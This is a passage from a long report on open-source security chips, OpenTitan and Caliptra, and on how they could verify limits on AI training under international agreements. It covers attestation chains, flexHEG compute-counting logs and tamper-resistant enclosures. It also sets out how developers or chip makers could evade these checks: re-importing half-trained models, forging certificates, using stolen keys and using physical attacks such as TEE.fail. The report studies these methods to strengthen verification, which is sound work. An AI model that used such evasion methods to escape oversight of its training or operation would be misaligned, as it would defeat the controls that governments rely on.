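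An independent laboratory cannot easily order an Earl Grey chip. lowRISC says the existing chips are not sold on the open market, although Google invites readers of its announcement to buy one from a commercial partner or manufacture their own. Ran Klier of Nuvoton told The Stack, a technology news site, that open-market sales were a long-term plan and would need much more customer support. For now, the simplest way to get a sample is probably to buy a Chromebook and remove the chip.

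The partners are already designing a successor, Earl Grey 2, partly because a large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. To guard against this, the first Earl Grey can also check its boot software with SLH-DSA, a signature scheme whose security depends only on hash functions. Earl Grey 2 will add ML-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for exchanging keys. The security of both depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. lowRISC's *OpenTitan Earl Grey 2 to support CHERI and PQC* (2026) explains that some of these schemes became standards only in August 2024, more than a year after the RTL freeze, and that they need more memory and faster circuits.

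NIST has approved ML-DSA and ML-KEM, which are based on lattices, as resistant to quantum computers. SLH-DSA is based on hashes instead, so an advance against lattice problems would not by itself weaken the first chip's boot signatures. No update can replace code in a boot ROM, so its signature scheme has to last as long as the chip. A chip meant to stay in service for many years would be safer with a hash-based scheme available alongside the lattice ones.

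### What the project publishes

OpenTitan uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy, change and manufacture the design. The licence also lets a manufacturer keep its additions secret, as OpenTitan's *Frequently Asked Questions* points out. A company can therefore sell a chip "based on OpenTitan" that contains unpublished circuits.

Google's 2025 announcement lists what the partners provide: RTL, verification code, integration guidelines and reference firmware. That list stops well short of the factory.

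| Part of the chip or project | Public | Closed or unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Digital circuits | RTL for the processor, cryptographic engines, key manager and controllers | Any additions a manufacturer makes |
| Firmware | Boot ROM, ROM_EXT and cryptographic library | The firmware a device owner adds, unless the owner publishes it |
| Tests | Test code, regular results and coverage figures | – |
| Documentation | Specifications and programmers' guides | Advanced integration guides and certification documents, for paying members |
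| Analogue block | Description of its connections, and a simulation model | The circuit itself |
| Flash and one-time memory | RTL of the controllers, and a simulation model of the one-time memory | The memory cells and their circuits |
| Cell library and PDK | – | Missing from Google's list of published material |
| Final netlist and layout | – | Missing from Google's list of published material |
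| Manufacturing process | – | lowRISC announces a new process for Earl Grey 2 but names neither the old nor the new one |
| Design tools | Open programs for simulation and building | Commercial programs for verification, sign-off and tape-out |

lowRISC is frank about the gap. It tells prospective chip designers that they will need analogue circuits, memories and power circuits from vendors and foundries, and that these are typically closed. The public RTL contains stand-ins for some of them. OpenTitan's list of blocks describes the one-time memory as a "simulation model", for example, and a comment in a public copy of the chip's top-level code, hosted by Open Se Cura, notes that the analogue block contains a model of an oscillator. The stand-ins let an outsider simulate the whole chip, but the factory builds something else in their place.

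The analogue block matters more than its size suggests because it generates the chip's random numbers, as four streams of bits at about 50 kHz. The published logic checks those bits for signs of failure, which would catch a broken generator but not necessarily one designed to be predictable. A manufacturer could replace the random source with a cipher running on a secret key. The output would pass ordinary statistical tests, but the manufacturer could predict it, along with any key the chip generated from it. There is no sign that Nuvoton has done this, but a rival state would want to rule it out and could not do so by reading the RTL.

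The block also contains sensors that detect physical attacks, and Nuvoton controls the settings for most of its countermeasures. When a sensor raises an alarm during startup, the boot code looks up the response in one-time memory. OpenTitan's specification recommends four options, from ignoring the alarm to halting immediately. Two chips with the same RTL and boot code could therefore react differently to the same attack. To know what a particular chip will do, an inspector also needs the contents of its one-time memory.

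The partners rely on commercial software too. Cadence, one of the largest makers of EDA tools, became a project partner in May 2026 and continues to supply software for design, verification and tape-out, according to lowRISC's *Cadence Joins OpenTitan as a Tools Partner to Accelerate Open-Source Silicon Security* (2026). Real Intent supplies programs that check RTL for errors before physical design begins, according to lowRISC's *Real Intent Joins OpenTitan as Tools Partner to Strengthen Open-Source Silicon Sign-Off* (2026). Neither announcement names the program that synthesised the Nuvoton chip.

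Without these licences, an outsider can still simulate the RTL with the open program Verilator, or use the project's ready-made files to run the design on an FPGA, a chip whose logic the user can reconfigure. This lets them watch the published boot code run on the published processor, though only with substitutes for Nuvoton's analogue circuits and memories. They would need the final netlist and layout to check what the factory received.

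### Tests and outside evaluation

Google reports that tests cover more than 90 per cent of the design, both for individual blocks and for the complete Earl Grey chip, and that over 40,000 tests run every night. According to OpenTitan's home page, however, the "nightly" tests run several times a week. The project publishes the results for each block, so outsiders can see when a test fails, which few chip companies allow.

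Coverage figures are easy to misread. *Code coverage* measures how much of the RTL the tests exercise, and *functional coverage* measures how many of the situations in the test plan have occurred. A test that runs the counter that should stop at ten only from zero to five executes its main line of code, but would never reveal that the designer had typed `count <= 10` and made it stop at eleven. High coverage shows that engineers tested thoroughly for the problems they thought of, but it is weaker evidence against a flaw that someone designed to escape the tests.

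Physical attacks on the chip require a laboratory. Fraunhofer AISEC tested engineering samples and production chips, assuming a highly capable attacker with physical access. It opened the packages with chemicals and precision milling, located important circuits by the faint light that transistors emit, and attacked them with lasers and electromagnetic pulses. It also checked whether keys leaked through side channels. The targets included the processor, the memory and the cryptographic engines.

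Fraunhofer AISEC reports that the work led to "several hardening measures" for future chips. Its public accounts leave out what the weaknesses were and how hard they were to exploit, so outsiders cannot tell how close the experts came to breaking the chip. Outsiders can repeat some of the work, however, because the project has published its test framework for side-channel and fault-injection attacks. This is unusual, and it means that a second laboratory, perhaps one that a rival government trusts, could run the same attacks on its own sample and add others.

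Two facts limit how far outsiders can rely on the evaluation. The institute's laboratory holds a certificate at the highest level of Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products, but that certificate covers the laboratory, not the chip. The institute also worked closely with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, and joined the project as a testing partner in 2026. Working with the designers probably helped its staff find more problems, but a foreign government would still want its own experts to repeat the tests.

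Academic researchers have also studied the design. *Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* (2024) surveys outside work on the project, including security checks of the one-time memory controller. These traced how information flows through the controller to find out whether secrets can reach places they should not. Much of the other work in the survey uses OpenTitan as a platform for new ideas, such as monitoring the software on a larger processor, so it provides less evidence about whether the existing chip is secure.

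### AI audits of the RTL

Security flaws in RTL are hard to find because the code often looks reasonable. *When a Patch is Not Enough* (2018) tested an industry-standard verification tool on flaws planted in open chip designs. Seemingly minor coding errors became serious and hard to detect because of how a module interacted with surrounding logic. Automatic style checkers don't reliably identify security flaws either. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes using one to look for problems such as registers with no starting value. Most of its warnings were not vulnerabilities, and a person still had to work out whether a suspicious connection was dangerous.

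Language models are better suited to this because they can read the surrounding code and documentation. In an early experiment, described in *Fixing Hardware Security Bugs with Large Language Models* (2023), researchers damaged some of OpenTitan's security measures and asked models to repair them. By 2025, AI agents were searching for flaws themselves. In *MARVEL* (2025), they examined a deliberately flawed competition chip based on OpenTitan. In one report, they warned that software could read secret AES keys from registers that should have been write-only.

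MacDonald and colleagues then searched the real project. In their system, Mjolnir, one agent first studies the design and summarises which parts trust which. Other agents then read one file each and report possible flaws, and a reviewer tries to refute every report. For each report that survives, another agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw in a simulation without changing the original code. The reviewer then examines the test too.

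A single scan of Earl Grey's top-level RTL, about 23,500 lines, found five previously unknown security flaws. A scan of ROM_EXT found three more. The project's maintainers confirmed all eight, and there were no false alarms. The scans cost $146 and $47, or about $24 per flaw. By then, the project had been through seven years of public development and tens of thousands of regular tests, and sales had begun.

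MacDonald and colleagues count missing safeguards as well as flaws that an attacker could exploit directly, so the eight flaws are not necessarily all ways to break into a Chromebook. They are withholding details until the projects have fixed the flaws. They examined the code in the repository and do not say which flaws, if any, are in the chips already on sale. Any of the five RTL flaws that are in those chips will remain there.

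A clean scan would not show that the code is free of flaws either. The researchers tested Mjolnir against 34 known firmware bugs in Caliptra, another open root of trust. It found 10 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model used for the OpenTitan scans, and 17 with the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, Mjolnir had detected 18, but its reviewers wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied across five scans of the same Caliptra code, with 16 of the 25 distinct problems appearing in only one scan. If Mjolnir found the same share of flaws in Earl Grey's RTL as it did of the 34 known bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, its five findings would suggest roughly a dozen more. That is a very rough guess, since the languages and the kinds of flaw differ.

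Repeated scans with several models are the obvious remedy, and they are affordable. Three open projects already run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it scanned more than 800 of them in four months. Catching a flaw at that stage costs very little compared with manufacturing a new chip.

AI can also help prove that a security property holds, which is a different task from finding flaws. *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* covers security properties that AI wrote and commercial tools checked. For a root of trust, a useful property to prove would be that software can never read a particular key. Such a proof would cover only the RTL, not Nuvoton's analogue circuits.

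### Does publication help attackers?

The objection to open security chips is that an attacker can study the design for as long as they like, and a flaw in the boot ROM or the circuits stays in every chip already sold. AI makes this worse, since anyone with $146 and some skill can search for flaws the way Mjolnir does. Public fixes can also help attackers. MacDonald and colleagues found their 34 Caliptra bugs by going through 295 changes in the public repository, and an attacker could do the same and then look for devices that still run the old code. OpenTitan asks researchers to report flaws privately and publishes them only after a fix, but a fix to the ROM or the circuits can't reach chips already in use.

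Dom Rizzo, one of OpenTitan's founders, answered the objection in The Stack by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing cryptographic rule that a system should remain secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Google Cloud lists the same principle among the foundations of its data-centre security. The principle suits ciphers and digital logic better than physical defences, where knowing the position of a sensor or a key store can save an attacker weeks of work. OpenTitan's logic is public and its analogue sensors are not, which partly reflects this difference, although commercial secrecy is probably the main reason.

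In the same article, Mark Hayter of Rivos made the more practical argument that users of a closed chip have to wait for its manufacturer to fix a flaw, while users of an open one can put in a temporary fix themselves. This is true of flaws in firmware if the users control the keys that approve updates, but not of flaws in the boot ROM.

Closed designs have also had serious flaws. Apple does not publish SecureROM, the boot ROM of its phones and tablets. In 2019 the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, reported that attackers could use a flaw in it to run any code. Secrecy had not kept people from finding the flaw, and Apple could not remove it with an update. MacDonald and colleagues cite it as an example of a flaw that persists in every device already made.

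Security chips can fail even after passing expert evaluation. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab showed in *EUCLEAK* that chips from Infineon, a leading manufacturer, leaked secret signing keys through a side channel. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 certification evaluations at the highest levels. The evaluators had worked under confidentiality agreements, and other researchers could not easily check what they had missed. The case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on one laboratory's assessment of OpenTitan.

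Neither case shows that publication would have exposed the flaw sooner. OpenTitan's history gives reason to doubt it, since eight flaws went unnoticed in its public code until somebody ran the right search. Publication lets people look for flaws, but they also need the skill, the time and a reason to do so. Secrecy slows attackers down, at least those who would have to reconstruct a design from the chip, but it also shuts out most of the people who would report a flaw instead of exploiting it.

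Secrecy offers much less protection in an agreement between rival states, since the most capable attackers would already have seen the design. Security then depends on thorough review before manufacture. AI audits help defenders most at that stage, because defenders can still fix the flaws they find. Once the chips are in use, the same audits help attackers more.

lowRISC cites AI-assisted attacks as one reason for a new defence in Earl Grey 2. The technology, called CHERI, attaches limits to every reference a program makes to memory, and the processor blocks any access outside them. This should stop many common attacks, but it would not catch a program that simply forgets to ask whether a caller has permission. Of the 34 Caliptra bugs, 15 involved missing permission checks, faulty authentication or similar errors of logic. Careful review of the design will still have to find those. lowRISC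 expects to keep adding Earl Grey 2's design to the public repository through the first half of 2027, so outsiders can begin that review while the engineers are still able to change the circuits.

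## What can a root of trust report about an AI accelerator?

OpenTitan's Earl Grey is a separate chip that sits beside a device's main processor. Caliptra, the other open root of trust that the flexHEG reports suggest building on, is a block that companies put inside the main chip, which may be a server processor, an AI accelerator or a storage controller. Caliptra can report which chip it belongs to and which firmware that chip loaded. It cannot report what the chip then computed, which is what most proposed limits on AI development concern.

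AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started Caliptra in 2022, according to *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry group for open hardware, hosts the code. Anyone may contribute, but the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, according to the CHIPS Alliance slide deck *Caliptra* (2025). A reviewer working for a rival government could therefore read all the code and propose changes, but would have no say in whether the founders accept them.

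The designers kept the block small so that many companies would adopt it without changing it. The complete version has about 1.64 million logic gates, roughly one and a half times as many as the Basilisk chip. About 62 per cent of the block's gates are in the circuits that encrypt, sign, and store or move keys. Bryankel adds that outside firms do the formal verification and that the project publishes its test results with each release.

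### Versions and products

The newest version of Caliptra listed in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra releases* is 2.1. CHIPS Alliance (2025) announced its RTL in October 2025. Version 2.0 added ML-DSA signatures on firmware, and 2.1 added ML-KEM and a system for managing the keys of encrypted storage drives. CHIPS Alliance (2026) listed talks about version 2.2's new features for an industry conference in October 2026, so that version may have been released since.

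It is harder to find out which chips contain Caliptra. Soon after the launch, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Google and Microsoft aimed to have it in their own chips in 2024, with AMD soon after. The article also predicted that the two cloud companies would eventually require it in the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. In October 2025, Bryankel wrote of "broad adoption" but named no product.

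The named products with Caliptra come from smaller companies. ScaleFlux announced its FC5116 storage controller as the first of its kind to include Caliptra, according to DBTA's *ScaleFlux to Accelerate Innovation with Expanded Storage and Memory Technology*. Axiado describes Caliptra as part of its server-security chip. Among AI accelerators, AMD's MI455X has a root of trust in its silicon, but Jon Peddie Research's *AMD Instinct 455X targets Nvidia's Rubin directly* does not name the design. It is therefore unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale contains Caliptra.

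### From device secret to signed report

Suppose an accelerator contains Caliptra, and its owner tells a verifier that the accelerator runs version 7 of the manufacturer's firmware. The verifier already has the hash of version 7. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification describes a chain of keys that connects a random number inside the chip to a signed report that the verifier can check.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a random number, the device secret, into the chip's fuses in encrypted form. Caliptra derives a key pair from it, and the manufacturer signs a certificate for the public half. This pair is the chip's factory identity.
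2. When the chip arrives, its owner can burn in up to two more random numbers of 16 bytes each. Caliptra combines them with the device secret to derive a second key pair, the owner identity. The factory identity key signs its certificate.
3. Each time the chip powers on from cold, the hardware decrypts the device secret, derives the factory identity from it and immediately erases the decrypted copy. Permanent boot code then checks the signatures on Caliptra's own firmware and hashes its first stage. It mixes that hash, along with the chip's security settings, into the secret behind the owner identity. The result is a third key pair, and the owner identity key signs its certificate.
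4. The first stage of the firmware does the same for the main stage, which produces a fourth key pair and another certificate.
5. The accelerator's boot code hashes version 7 and hands the hash to Caliptra before running it. Caliptra stores the hash.
6. The verifier sends a fresh random number. Caliptra returns a signed statement containing that number and the stored hashes, together with the certificates.
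7. The verifier follows the certificates back to the manufacturer, checks that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with those it expected.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old report. If the owner had installed altered Caliptra firmware and got past the signature check, steps 3 and 4 would have produced different keys, much as in OpenTitan. If the owner had altered version 7, the hash in the report would not match the expected one.

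The certificates also show whether the chip is still in a manufacturing state, whether its debugging port is locked, and whose keys approve its firmware. The port's status matters because an open debugging port can expose everything the chip is doing. When its debugging port is unlocked, Caliptra wipes its keys and uses a publicly known debugging secret instead, so it can no longer sign as the same device. From Caliptra 2.0 on, every certificate carries two signatures, one based on elliptic curves and one using ML-DSA. If a verifier requires both, a forger would have to break both schemes.

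The owner identity in step 2 protects against someone in the supply chain copying the device secret before delivery and later using it to impersonate the chip. The thief would not know the random numbers that the owner adds after delivery, unless the thief also impersonated the chip during installation. In a treaty, however, the owner is the party under suspicion, so inspectors would want to be present when the owner adds the numbers, and to record the resulting public key with the chip in front of them.

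### What the signed report leaves out

If an accelerator's firmware and settings stay the same, its reports after a month of training a forbidden model and after a month of sitting idle will be identical except for the random number and the signature. According to CHIPS Alliance, Caliptra's processor sits idle after start-up, waiting for mailbox requests. The specification limits Caliptra's uses to powering on a system or starting a task, and does not require it to be able to handle the data flowing through the chip at full speed.

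| Claim | Does the signed report support it? |
|---|---|
| This is a particular chip from a particular manufacturer | Yes, if the device secret is still secret and the manufacturer certified the right key |
| Caliptra runs known firmware with debugging locked | Yes, on the same conditions |
| The accelerator loaded version 7 of its firmware | Yes, if the code that measured version 7 was honest |
| The accelerator performed fewer than a given number of operations | No |
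| The accelerator trained, or did not train, a particular model | No |
| The rest of the chip behaves as its designer claims | No |

The third claim is weaker than it looks because, in the simpler of Caliptra's two modes, the accelerator's own boot code measures the accelerator's firmware. Malicious boot code could load an altered version and give Caliptra the hash of the genuine one, which Caliptra would sign with a valid signature. The specification's table of threats lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip, but the countermeasure entry for this threat is blank.

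Version 2.0 introduced a second mode, in which Caliptra itself authenticates and measures the firmware of a small controller. The controller then fetches the rest of the chip's firmware and submits each piece to Caliptra for approval. The verifier can now check the hash of the controller's code instead of relying on the controller to identify it. But the verifier still has to know that this code submits every piece of firmware for approval, and that no closed-design circuit elsewhere on the chip can run other code.

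The accelerator's firmware could include a counter that reports how many operations the chip has performed. Attestation would show that this firmware was loaded. A government that trusts the chip company might accept the count, but a rival government would be relying on a closed accelerator to run the counter correctly and to include all of its work in the count.

### Attesting to the monitor instead

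Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG interlock monitors the accelerator from outside, on its only data path. An open root of trust can attest that the interlock's guarantee processor runs the agreed monitoring code. This is much more useful than the same attestation about the accelerator, because the monitoring code has access to the traffic and the verifier can read the code's source.

The interlocks must also protect the data they exchange. In the protocol Petrie and Aarne outline, the developer first declares which devices will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up its partners' public keys, generates a session key and sends every partner an encrypted copy. It then encrypts all its outgoing data with that session key. Using one key per sender is fast, but an attacker who compromises one device could impersonate every device that sends data to it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders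 occasionally sign a summary of past messages with their private keys, which the compromised device does not have.

The guarantee processor may not be able to identify a workload from its traffic alone, because one accelerator's share of a training run may look like ordinary matrix multiplication. To check what is being run, it could require the developer to declare each operation, and then recompute a random part of each result itself. If a developer declared one large multiplication but performed another, so that nearly every number in the result was wrong, recomputing even a few of those numbers would almost certainly expose the false declaration.

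Keeping a full record of these declarations becomes impractical in a large cluster. Petrie and Aarne estimate that an accelerator might run ten small programs a second, each taking about a kilobyte to describe. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would add a gigabyte to the record every second, and a million accelerators would add ten, which is more than a storage drive can write. A verifier who only wants to know how much computation went into a model needs a much smaller record.

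### Counting operations across three accelerators

The number of operations used to train a model is a rough proxy for its capabilities, and some AI regulations already use it. The number is hard to check from what a developer reports. For example, a company with its own data centre could say that 80 per cent of its chips were serving users when all of them were training one model.

Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every accelerator whose work could have influenced the data it now holds. At the start, the operator switches every accelerator off and on again to erase leftover data, and each interlock gives itself a new identifier and a count of zero. Its own entry then rises as its accelerator works. Whenever it sends data, it attaches its whole log. The receiving interlock compares the two logs entry by entry and keeps the higher number:

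*new entry = max(own entry, received entry)*

In this example, accelerator A does some work and shares the result with accelerators B and C, which work on it at the same time and send their results back. A then finishes the job. The numbers could be in any unit, such as 10²⁰ operations.

| Event | A's log | B's log | C's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 | A 2,000 | empty | empty |
| A sends its result to B and C | A 2,000 | A 2,000 | A 2,000 |
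| B performs 1,000; C performs 500 | A 2,000 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |
| B and C send their results to A | A 2,000, B 1,000, C 500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |
| A performs 400 more | A 2,400, B 1,000, C 500 | A 2,000, B 1,000 | A 2,000, C 500 |

When A exports the finished data, its log adds up to 3,900. That is the correct total.

A single running total on each device would be simpler but would count some work more than once. B would return a total of 3,000 and C a total of 2,500, each including the 2,000 that A had done at the start. If A added both to its own 2,000 and then did its last 400, it would report 7,900, with its first 2,000 counted three times. The error would be far larger in real training because accelerators exchange results constantly. If two devices added each other's totals to their own, the totals would double with every exchange and be about a thousand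 times too high after ten.

Keeping only the highest total does not work either. A would keep B's 3,000, discard C's 2,500, add 400 and report 3,400, which omits all of C's work. The interlock needs an entry for each source to distinguish new work from work it has already counted.

Each log entry needs 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count, so a cluster of a million accelerators would need around 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this insignificant next to the gigabytes that accelerators typically exchange. Whether an open chip could handle those gigabytes is a separate problem.

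An interlock may have to send its log before it has finished sending the data, while its accelerator keeps working and influences the data still to be sent. The interlock can allow for this by overstating its own entry. For example, if B's count is 1,000, B's interlock could declare 1,050 and halt the transfer if the count reached 1,050 before the transfer ended. These small overstatements do not accumulate, because the receiver keeps the higher of two entries from the same source instead of adding them.

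### Ways around the count

A developer could try to hide earlier training operations by exporting a half-trained model, starting a new session with an empty log and importing the model as "training data". To prevent this, the interlock would record the hash and size of all data from outside. An auditor could then confirm that they had inspected data with that hash and found, for example, that people had written it.

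Petrie and Aarne also suggest that the interlock accept outside data only after the data's hash has been on record for a set period, such as three months. They estimate that if each session could perform at most 10²⁶ operations, reaching 10²⁷ by repeated restarts would take about two and a half years. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to keep developers from combining simultaneous runs, since accelerators working on one model have to exchange results quickly. Small amounts of unexplained data could enter freely as long as the log kept a total.

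Some computation can influence a model without appearing in its log. Suppose a hundred accelerators search for a worked solution to a hard problem, to use as training material, and only the one that succeeds sends anything on. The log will contain only that accelerator's operations, although the developer needed all hundred to be reasonably sure of a success. Petrie and Aarne mention such failed attempts as a possible exception to their count.

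The larger difficulty is determining how many operations each accelerator has performed, which everything else depends on. Petrie and Aarne assume that the interlock can do this and suggest reading the accelerator's performance counters, scanning the code it runs or estimating from its power use. But the counters and the machinery that runs the code are both part of the closed accelerator, so relying on either requires some of the trust that the interlock was meant to make unnecessary.

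The time an accelerator has been switched on gives a cruder upper bound on its work, but one that depends much less on accurate reporting by the accelerator. If an accelerator can perform at most 100 units of work an hour and has been on for 20 hours, it cannot have performed more than 2,000, whatever its counters show. This bound overstates the work of any chip that spends time idle or waiting for data, so it would suit a developer who is far below an agreed limit better than one who is close to it. The verifier also has to know the chip's true maximum speed.

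### When the owner can open the server

Attestation depends on the device's signing key staying secret, since anyone who extracts it can sign any report they like. Cloud companies already rely on attestation for *confidential computing*, which means running customers' work in trusted execution environments. The attestation is supposed to convince a remote customer that this protection is switched on.

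In October 2025, academic researchers showed that physical access to a server can defeat attestation. In their attack, TEE.fail, they put inexpensive hardware between the processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted traffic. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same pattern, which let them recover secrets, including the keys behind Intel's attestation reports. They then forged reports that passed as genuine, and could also make unprotected work on Nvidia's AI chips look protected. Related attacks worked against AMD's server processors.

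Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks of this kind from their threat models and rely on the data centre's operator to keep attackers out, so the products did not fail by the companies' own standards. Under an AI treaty, however, the operator may be the attacker.

Publishing the RTL would not have prevented these attacks. The way the processors encrypted memory was already public, and the manufacturers had accepted its weakness against someone with access to the wiring. A reviewer with the complete source code could have confirmed the problem but not fixed it in chips already in use.

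Caliptra would resist this method better because it keeps its private keys in a vault inside the chip that software cannot read, rather than in external memory. CHIPS Alliance says a reasonably skilled attacker can get around a root of trust that sits on the circuit board as a separate chip by tampering with its connections, while one inside the main chip is much harder to reach. But these advantages come from where the circuits are, so a closed design can have them too.

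Caliptra's threat model covers attackers who probe the chip's pins, disturb its voltage, heat or chill it, or measure its electromagnetic emissions, but it excludes attacks that open the package. Even for the attacks it covers, the specification strongly recommends but does not require countermeasures against deliberate faults and leaks through power use, and it leaves the physical design to the company building the chip. As with OpenTitan, the RTL alone is therefore not enough to determine how well a particular chip resists attack.

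Open code can help a forger once a device secret has leaked. According to the Caliptra specification, a thief with the secret could derive the factory identity and create a complete set of false certificates beneath it. The thief can run Caliptra's published code on an ordinary computer, whereas with a closed design they would first have to work out how the chip derives its keys. The random numbers used in the owner identity prevent this forgery only if the thief does not have them, and a cheating owner might extract both the numbers and the secret from the same fuses.

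A verifier who expects physical attacks also needs flexHEG's secure enclosure, with the interlock inside it. Otherwise the owner could tamper with the wires between the interlock and the accelerator and feed the interlock false data.

Petrie and Aarne discuss a design that derives a secret key from the electrical properties of a mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the wall destroys the key, and this needs no battery. But measuring the mesh and regenerating the key can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. The enclosure would therefore also need powered sensors that react within milliseconds. The key is also exposed whenever the chip uses it, because it then travels along wires and sits in registers that a fine enough probe might read.

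An enclosure around a whole rack would be quicker to design than one around each chip and could work with several makes of accelerator. However, technicians would have to open it to replace a failed part, and an attacker who got in once would have access to every chip inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest installing spare accelerators so that the rack can tolerate a few failures.

Enclosures could also send frequent signals that all is well, and inspectors would investigate any enclosure that stopped sending them. To cheat unnoticed, an owner would then have to open the enclosure, reach the keys and keep the signals going without a gap.

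## Who controls the keys and updates of an open chip?

A company can publish a chip's design but has to keep its signing keys secret. Two companies could build identical chips from the OpenTitan files, and each chip would still run only the boot software that its own company had signed. So even a verifier who has read all the source code needs to know who holds the keys and what the holders can do with them.

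OpenTitan divides the keys between two parties. The *silicon creator* is the company responsible for the chip, and the *silicon owner* holds the keys that approve the chip's main firmware. The silicon owner need not be the party that has the chip in its data centre.

### Keys and certificates at the factory

OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* describes two ways a chip can get its first secrets. In *injection*, a secure server on the factory floor generates the secrets, encrypts them for one particular chip and sends them to it. In *self-generation*, the chip makes its own secrets from its internal random source and exports only a public key. In both cases, the server then uses one of the creator's keys to sign a certificate as evidence that the chip is genuine.

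A chip's creator can keep copies of the secrets it injects. OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys* lists a root key and a seed that the creator loads at manufacture, and another secret that it builds into the chip's gates before the design goes to the factory. A creator that kept all of these could sign false reports in the chip's name. Even a very complete public release of the design has to leave out the secret in the gates.

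A chip that generates its own keys avoids the copies, provided that its random source is trustworthy, and in Earl Grey that source is one of the closed analogue circuits. But the creator still controls the certificates. It could sign one for a key pair that exists only on a laptop, which would then pass as a genuine chip. Reading the RTL would not reveal this, so, as with Caliptra, inspectors would have to record each chip's public key in person. The creator can also revoke a genuine chip's certificate, which would make the chip look illegitimate to anyone who relies on the creator's revocation list.

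OpenTitan's procedure does not entrust the chip's secrets to the foundry or the packaging company, but it depends on the two not colluding to defeat the server's check that a chip is genuine. A company buying from independent suppliers can reasonably assume they won't collude, but that assumption is much less reasonable if one government can give orders to both.

### Debugging access

OpenTitan ties debugging access to a *life-cycle state* recorded in memory that the chip can write only once. These are the main states in OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*:

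| State | Debugging | What limits or permits it |
|---|---|---|
| Test, unlocked | Open | The chip cannot yet hold its root secrets |
| Production | Closed | The creator's repair token can move the chip to repair |
| Production, final | Closed | The chip can never enter repair |
| Repair | Open | The hardware first erases the owner's data, and the chip's keys change |
| Scrap | None; the chip is dead | Entry needs no consent from the owner |

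The creator controls the repair token, which is different for every chip. OpenTitan's *Provisioning System* describes encrypting each token so that only a key in an offline security module can recover it, and keeping no copy on the factory server. The owner does not rely only on the creator's good conduct, because the chip's keys depend on its life-cycle state. A chip in repair derives different keys, so the creator can neither decrypt the owner's secrets nor sign as the owner's device. Anyone can check this limit on the token's use in the published RTL, which is what advocates of openness want it to allow.

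The final production state would probably be the safer choice for a treaty, although it would make faulty chips harder to diagnose. The scrap state needs more thought because OpenTitan requires that nothing stop the transition to it once the chip receives the correct command. A suspicious government would want to know who, and which software, could send that command.

On Caliptra, holders of authorised signing keys can unlock debugging on production chips, according to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*. OpenTitan rejected this option because an outsider could take control of a device without its processor detecting the takeover.

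### The creator's permanent key

The creator still has influence over the chip after it leaves the factory. Only the creator can sign a new version of ROM_EXT, the second program to run at startup, which checks the owner's firmware. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* states that a chip's owner can change during its lifetime but its creator cannot change.

A creator that turned hostile, or whose government compelled it to help, could sign a ROM_EXT that accepts firmware from someone other than the owner. Such a version might also be able to read the owner's stored data. OpenTitan derives separate keys for attestation and for *sealing*, which means encrypting data so that only the same chip can read it. The attestation keys change whenever the code changes, but the sealing keys have to stay the same, or the owner would lose the data with each update. ROM_EXT itself supplies the values that keep the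 sealing keys constant, so a hostile version could presumably supply the same values and obtain the same keys.

A creator that signs a malicious version of ROM_EXT faces two obstacles. First, someone has to write that version into the chip's memory, which normally requires the owner's cooperation or physical access. Second, the chip's next attestation report would contain a different hash for ROM_EXT. If outsiders can compile the published source code into a file identical to the official one, they can compare its hash with the one in the report and identify a version that nobody has reviewed. Open firmware therefore makes such an attack easier to detect, but it doesn't prevent the creator from signing malicious code.

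Anyone who stole the creator's signing key would have the same power. Chips have four slots for each type of creator key. The creator can mark a stolen key as revoked in chips it has not yet made, but chips it made before discovering the theft would still accept the key.

### Transferring ownership

The owner's keys are a different matter, because OpenTitan lets one owner hand a chip to another without the creator's approval. In the version of the procedure that names a specific recipient, OpenTitan sets out these steps:

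1. The current owner signs an unlock command containing the new owner's public key and a fresh random number from the chip.
2. The new owner receives the chip and writes in a configuration with its own keys. ROM_EXT checks that this is the owner named in the command.
3. The new owner installs firmware signed with one of those keys, and the chip tries to start it. If that fails, the old firmware is still there.
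4. If it works, the new owner signs an activation command. The chip locks itself to the new owner and erases the previous owner's firmware.

None of these signatures comes from the creator. An older version of the procedure, described in OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer*, let the creator approve a new owner but not unlock a chip that its current owner had locked. A buyer can therefore stop the seller from deciding which applications the chip runs. The buyer still depends on the creator for ROM_EXT, the original certificate, and the recovery of a chip left with no valid owner.

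A company can also disable transfer for a whole product and store its own keys as those of a fixed owner. Two products with the same public RTL can therefore differ in whether a buyer can ever take control.

Under a treaty, an international body could become the silicon owner of the guarantee processors in every member's data centres. OpenTitan suggests that an owner might keep its main key offline and require several people to approve each use, and one configuration prevents any later transfer of ownership. However, the chip checks only a single signature, so it cannot distinguish a signature approved by five governments from one made by an official acting alone.

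### Requiring several signatures

FlexHEG's designers want the device itself to count the approvals. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the guarantee processor stores the public keys of *n* parties. It hashes a proposed update, checks each signature against that hash, ignores duplicates and unknown signers, and installs the update only if at least *k* parties have signed. Blocking an update takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals. (*International Security Applications* gives the number as *n* − *k*, which is one too few.)

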